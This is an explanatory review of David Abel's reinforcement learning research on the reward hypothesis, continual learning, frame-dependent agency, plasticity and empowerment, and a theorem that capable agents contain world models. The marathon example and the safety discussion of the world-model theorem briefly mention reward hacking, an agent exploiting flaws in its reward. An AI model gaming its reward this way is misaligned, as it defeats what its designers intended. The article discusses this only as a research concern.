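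Completeness is the axiom that philosophers disagree about. Ruth Chang has argued that some values, such as justice and mercy, can't be ranked against each other, which is different from being equally good. At the journal club, the psychologist Alison Gopnik raised Bernard Williams's similar example of the painter Gauguin choosing between his family and his art. The neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward, arguing that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as eating an apple and walking on the beach. When people seem to break the axioms, it might only be because their limited brains use shortcuts.

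Abel replied that it's useful to know what the reward view commits us to, whether or not we accept it. DeWeese's argument is good evidence that brains can choose between very different things, but weaker evidence that one option is always at least as good as the other, because Gauguin had to do something even if his options could not be ranked.

### Is reward enough?

In the same year as the Markov reward paper, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton published *Reward is enough*. They proposed that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour with most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Singh and Precup co-wrote both papers, and Abel told TalkRL that the two papers can "exist in harmony". They are compatible because one well-chosen reward could be enough to produce intelligence even if no reward could express many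 other goals.

Other researchers reject the claim about intelligence itself. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. Precup has since qualified the claim in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026), written with Harutyunyan and Dabney, who also co-wrote the 2021 Markov reward paper with her. The 2026 paper argues that reward alone is insufficient when the agent's current state doesn't contain everything it needs to know. Such an agent may have to take notes or tidy its workspace, but these actions bring no immediate reward, so the agent can't easily learn from reward that they are worth doing.

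They propose a second drive, coherence, meaning a good fit between the agent and its surroundings. In their sketch, complex numbers, which have a size and an angle, represent both the features of the environment and the weights the agent gives them. When the angles of a feature and its weight match, their product is a real number. Otherwise the product also has an imaginary part, which represents the agent's confusion. There is no algorithm or experiment to test this yet. They also accept that note-taking may, and should, end up maximising reward, so their objection is to reward as an explanation of how agents come to take notes, and it doesn't add to the list of goals that reward can't express.

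### Impossible rewards and wrong ones

AI safety researchers usually worry about a different problem, where a good reward exists but the designer writes a bad one. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) give the example of a runner training for a marathon who also aims to beat the previous day's time. The runner can earn the most reward for this extra goal by repeatedly getting slower and then improving. A reward that also penalises getting slower fixes the problem. For the door task, Alice needs a bigger state or a different way to specify goals. Abel and Ho list several alternatives that can express more than Markov reward, including temporal logic, which can state requirements about the order of events.

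The 2021 algorithm doesn't protect Alice from writing a bad reward, since she has to tell it which policies are good. If she mistakenly lists a harmful policy as acceptable, the algorithm will reward it.

The two problems can also occur together when software learns a reward from people's choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a case with three responses, where people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. This can happen even if each person's preferences are consistent, for example if three people rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The group's preferences break transitivity, so no reward can match all three majorities. The best-fitting reward rates the responses equally and predicts an even split for each pair, and asking more people with the same mix of rankings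 doesn't change that.

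## How does he think learning and agency should be defined?

The reward hypothesis is one of the three dogmas that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticised in *Three Dogmas* (2024). The other two concern the agent. They argue that RL has a standard model of the environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning isn't such a model, because it is just one way an agent might work. They also object to treating learning as the search for a solution. On that view, a program learning Go has no reason to keep learning once it has mastered the game.

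They want the field to drop both habits entirely. Researchers would instead look for a mathematical model of agents that might reveal general laws about them, and would study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving with no endpoint. On reward they ask only for more nuance: people should know which goals reward cannot express and be open to other ways of describing goals. The word "dogma" alludes to W. V. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", and they concede that it sounds harsher than they intend.

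In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose replacing the MDP, optimal policies, expected total reward as the main measure of success, and benchmarks divided into episodes. They think these are hard to give up one at a time because each depends on the others.

### Learning that never stops

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) had already tried to define precisely what it means for an agent to never stop learning. They define an agent as any rule that assigns probabilities to actions for each possible history. The designer chooses a set of behaviours the agent can adopt, called a basis, such as those given by every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A learning rule then picks one of these behaviours after each new experience, as gradient descent does for a network.

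An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly like one member of the basis. If no possible history leads to this, the agent is a continual learning agent. A problem is continual if all the best available agents are continual learning agents.

Their main example has ten MDPs with the same states and actions but different rewards and transitions. At each step, the environment has a 0.001 chance of switching between them. The agent sees its current state but not which MDP it is in. The basis contains policies that follow a set of value estimates but choose an action at random 15% of the time. Since no single policy stays best after a switch, the best agents never settle on one. In 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size received more reward on average than a version whose step size shrank to zero, a result the researchers call "unsurprising".

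The definition also covers cases that few people would call learning. Suppose Alice pays Bob for using the red door in the left room and the green door in the right room. If the basis contains only "always red" and "always green", the best agent has to switch between them forever, so the problem counts as continual even though Bob has nothing left to find out. If Alice adds "red on the left, green on the right" to the basis, the same problem is no longer continual.

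Abel and colleagues prove that almost every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that any definition of learning probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and that in practice the available memory and computing power limit the choice of basis. This is a good answer for a program, since its designer knows which weights it can have, but an animal has no designer, so the observer has to choose the basis.

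### Is a thermostat an agent?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about agency. They start from an existing definition, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that an observer can judge each of these four conditions only after making some choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

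Abel and his co-authors illustrate the difficulty of drawing a boundary around an agent with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the world. The source of an action seems obvious when a bird flaps its wings or a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, but in harder cases it depends on which variables a researcher includes in a causal model.

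An observer can too easily find a goal that fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of outputting 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so the observer needs an extra principle to pick out the meaningful goals.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count as adapting. A working thermostat turns the heating on below 20° and off above. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature. Assuming it meets the other three conditions for agency, it is an agent in the first frame and not in the second. Even Bob always using the red door can count as adapting. He could be constantly switching between two policies, following "red in the left room, green in the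 right room" whenever he is in the left room and the opposite policy whenever he is in the right room.

Depending on a reference frame doesn't by itself make agency arbitrary. Speed also depends on the frame, since a train passenger is still relative to the seat and moving relative to the ground. But nobody has rules for converting agency between frames, as physicists do for speed. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, though they think some principle may rank the frames. One candidate, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

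That principle rules out treating the rock as an agent, since a desire to reach the bottom adds nothing to an explanation based on gravity. The thermostat is less clear. Saying "it wants the room at 20°" is a quick way to predict what happens when someone opens a window, but an engineer with the wiring diagram doesn't need it. The best frame might therefore depend on who is making the prediction. Abel and his co-authors say it is unclear which principles are defensible, and they don't yet have a formal definition of a frame or a proof of their claim.

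### Plasticity and empowerment

Another option is to leave goals out and measure only influence, as the same sixteen researchers do in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025). Empowerment, a concept from 2005, is how much an agent's actions influence its later observations. Plasticity is how much its observations influence its later actions. The word comes from neuroscience, where it refers to the brain's ability to rewire itself, but this definition is new.

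They measure both with directed information, a quantity from communication theory. If the agent observes before it acts at each step, its plasticity is:

I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

Suppose someone knows all the agent's earlier actions and is trying to guess the next one. Each term is the average number of bits of uncertainty they would lose by also learning what the agent has observed. Empowerment swaps the roles of actions and observations, with a small adjustment for which comes first.

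Abel and colleagues extend directed information so that the observations and actions can come from any two windows of time. The choice of windows can change how much plasticity an agent is found to have. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a talk in March 2026, Hadi reports Abel saying that a language model might have high plasticity within one conversation but none over months in which nobody updates its weights.

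The first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The proof is short because agent and environment are both rules that turn a history into the next signal, so swapping their names turns one measure into the other. Abel gave TalkRL the example of two musicians. If Alice only repeats what Bob plays, her plasticity is high, and so is Bob's empowerment. He added that including reward would have broken this symmetry.

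The second result is a limit on the sum of the two. Take a window of N_A actions and a window of N_O observations, with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations at each step. Then:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(N_O log₂|O|, N_A log₂|A|)

The two quantities add up to the information that the windows share, which can't be more than the smaller window can hold. (The paper gives the length of a window from step a to step b as b − a. It should be b − a + 1, or the limit for a single step would be zero.)

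For example, a lamp shows 0 or 1 at random, the agent presses 0 or 1, and the lamp then shows whatever the agent pressed. The agent acts only once, so the limit is one bit.

| Agent | Plasticity (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the lamp | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the lamp 89% of the time and otherwise presses the opposite | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Ignores the lamp and presses at random | 0 | 1 |
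| Ignores the lamp and always presses 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect copier has no empowerment, even though its press sets the lamp, because anyone who saw the first light could already predict the second. The first three agents are at the limit, so each can gain plasticity only by losing empowerment, and vice versa. The last agent can gain a bit of either without losing any of the other. Abel also said in the talk that the tension matters only near the limit. An agent can also be highly plastic at one time and highly empowered at another.

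One odd consequence of these definitions is that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment. Even an agent that learns its way around the eleven-square grid by trial and error has none, because its own moves determine everything it observes. Abel and his co-authors accept this because such an environment could not have turned out any other way. They suggest measuring the influence on the agent's memory or beliefs instead.

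By the mirror relation, an agent that follows a deterministic rule has zero empowerment. This is awkward for their suggestion that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero, because a reliable thermostat would not count as an agent. It could count as one if empowerment meant the most influence that any agent in its place could have, which is closer to the 2005 definition. But then someone has to decide which other agents to consider, which looks like another choice of frame.

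Abel also presented two small experiments in which a Q-learning agent chose between two slot machines, each with a fixed chance of paying out. In one, he varied how often the agent chose at random. More randomness meant less plasticity, down to zero for a fully random agent, as the definition requires. In the other, he varied the agent's initial estimates of what the machines were worth. Agents with high initial estimates had more empowerment because they explored, while those with low estimates stuck to one machine. The experiments show how the measures behave in a very simple setting, but they don't test whether the measures are useful for building better agents.

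Alison Gopnik found it counterintuitive that more exploration went with less plasticity. Abel replied that exploring well requires empowerment first, to cause varied outcomes, and then plasticity, to respond to them. Choosing at random provides empowerment but not plasticity.

### What a capable agent has to know

An agent's behaviour can also reveal what it has learned about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many different goals. Jonathan Richens led the work, with Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt as co-authors.

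A goal in their theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to that depth, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who has the agent's policy can then work out each of the environment's transition probabilities, P, with an error of at most:

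√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose a move works 80% of the time, and the agent can choose to make it work either at most 70 times in 100 tries or more than 70 times. A competent agent should choose "more than 70". If the threshold is 90 instead, it should choose "at most 90". The threshold where its choice changes gives an estimate of the move's probability of working. For δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.06 for this move. Making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times the depth.

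The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy must be deterministic, and its goals must have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

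They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

Richens and his co-authors think this could help with AI safety. Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, but agents may become capable faster than people can build such models. The theorem suggests that people could instead extract the model from the agent itself. Its guarantee also gets stronger as the agent gets better at long tasks, where the researchers expect problems such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) to matter most.

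The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, though, which can matter a great deal for safety. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for the same agent is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and the researchers leave scalable extraction methods to future work. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

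### The argument over adaptation

When Abel presented *Three Dogmas* to the journal club in March 2026, Hadi asked him to define adaptation. Abel offered four possible definitions: having a special learning mechanism, changing behaviour because of experience, becoming less uncertain, and getting better at a task. Hadi still thought adaptation was the least developed part of the project. He wanted to know what an agent adapts to, over what timescale, and whether its behaviour or its internal representations change.

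Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also complain that Abel and his co-authors never define adaptation concretely. They look for an answer in evolution, which they say improves solutions to known problems but also produces variety without a goal. Organisms move into new niches where they have less competition, they and their environments change each other, and they survive by being good enough. Hamidi and Deacon think this kind of selection can happen within a single lifetime. The immune system, for example, generates many semi-random antibodies and selects the ones that work.

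This is a more specific account of adaptation than "keep improving", and some algorithms already search for novelty in this way. But according to Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light (Mani Hamidi)*, when Hamidi presented the paper to the club, Abel asked where the threshold comes from if an organism only has to be good enough. Hamidi admitted that he was leaving this to evolution.

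As Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge, evolution can't be the whole answer either, because it requires something that already survives and reproduces. They trace agency back to a pair of chemical processes that would each stop alone but keep each other going. They haven't shown how anything similar would work in a brain. Their standard is also very hard for RL agents to meet, because they doubt that an agent has any agency of its own if an engineer supplies its reward.

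Abel returned a week after Hamidi's talk to present plasticity. It answers two of Hadi's questions, since it measures behaviour and the choice of window sets the timescale. It doesn't require improvement, so an agent that gets worse with experience can have high plasticity. It also conflicts with the 2023 definition of continual learning. If Bob uses red doors for a thousand steps, then green doors for a thousand, and so on forever, he is a continual learner under that definition, relative to "always red" and "always green", but his plasticity is zero because he ignores everything he sees. The lamp copier has the most plasticity possible, though its rule never changes. Measuring the influence on an agent's policy instead of its actions would give the copier a plasticity of zero, but someone would again have to choose which policies to distinguish.

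Hadi also objected that plasticity and empowerment leave out internal models, which let an agent simulate what might happen before it acts. Abel agreed that internal models, goals and intentions were missing, and said the two measures were meant to be only part of the account. The world-models theorem supplies some of what is missing, but only for an agent whose goals are already known. Abel suggested treating reward as a special part of the observation and measuring how strongly the agent responds to it. He acknowledged that this wouldn't show whether the agent was acting in pursuit of a goal, and said he didn't yet have a full account of that.
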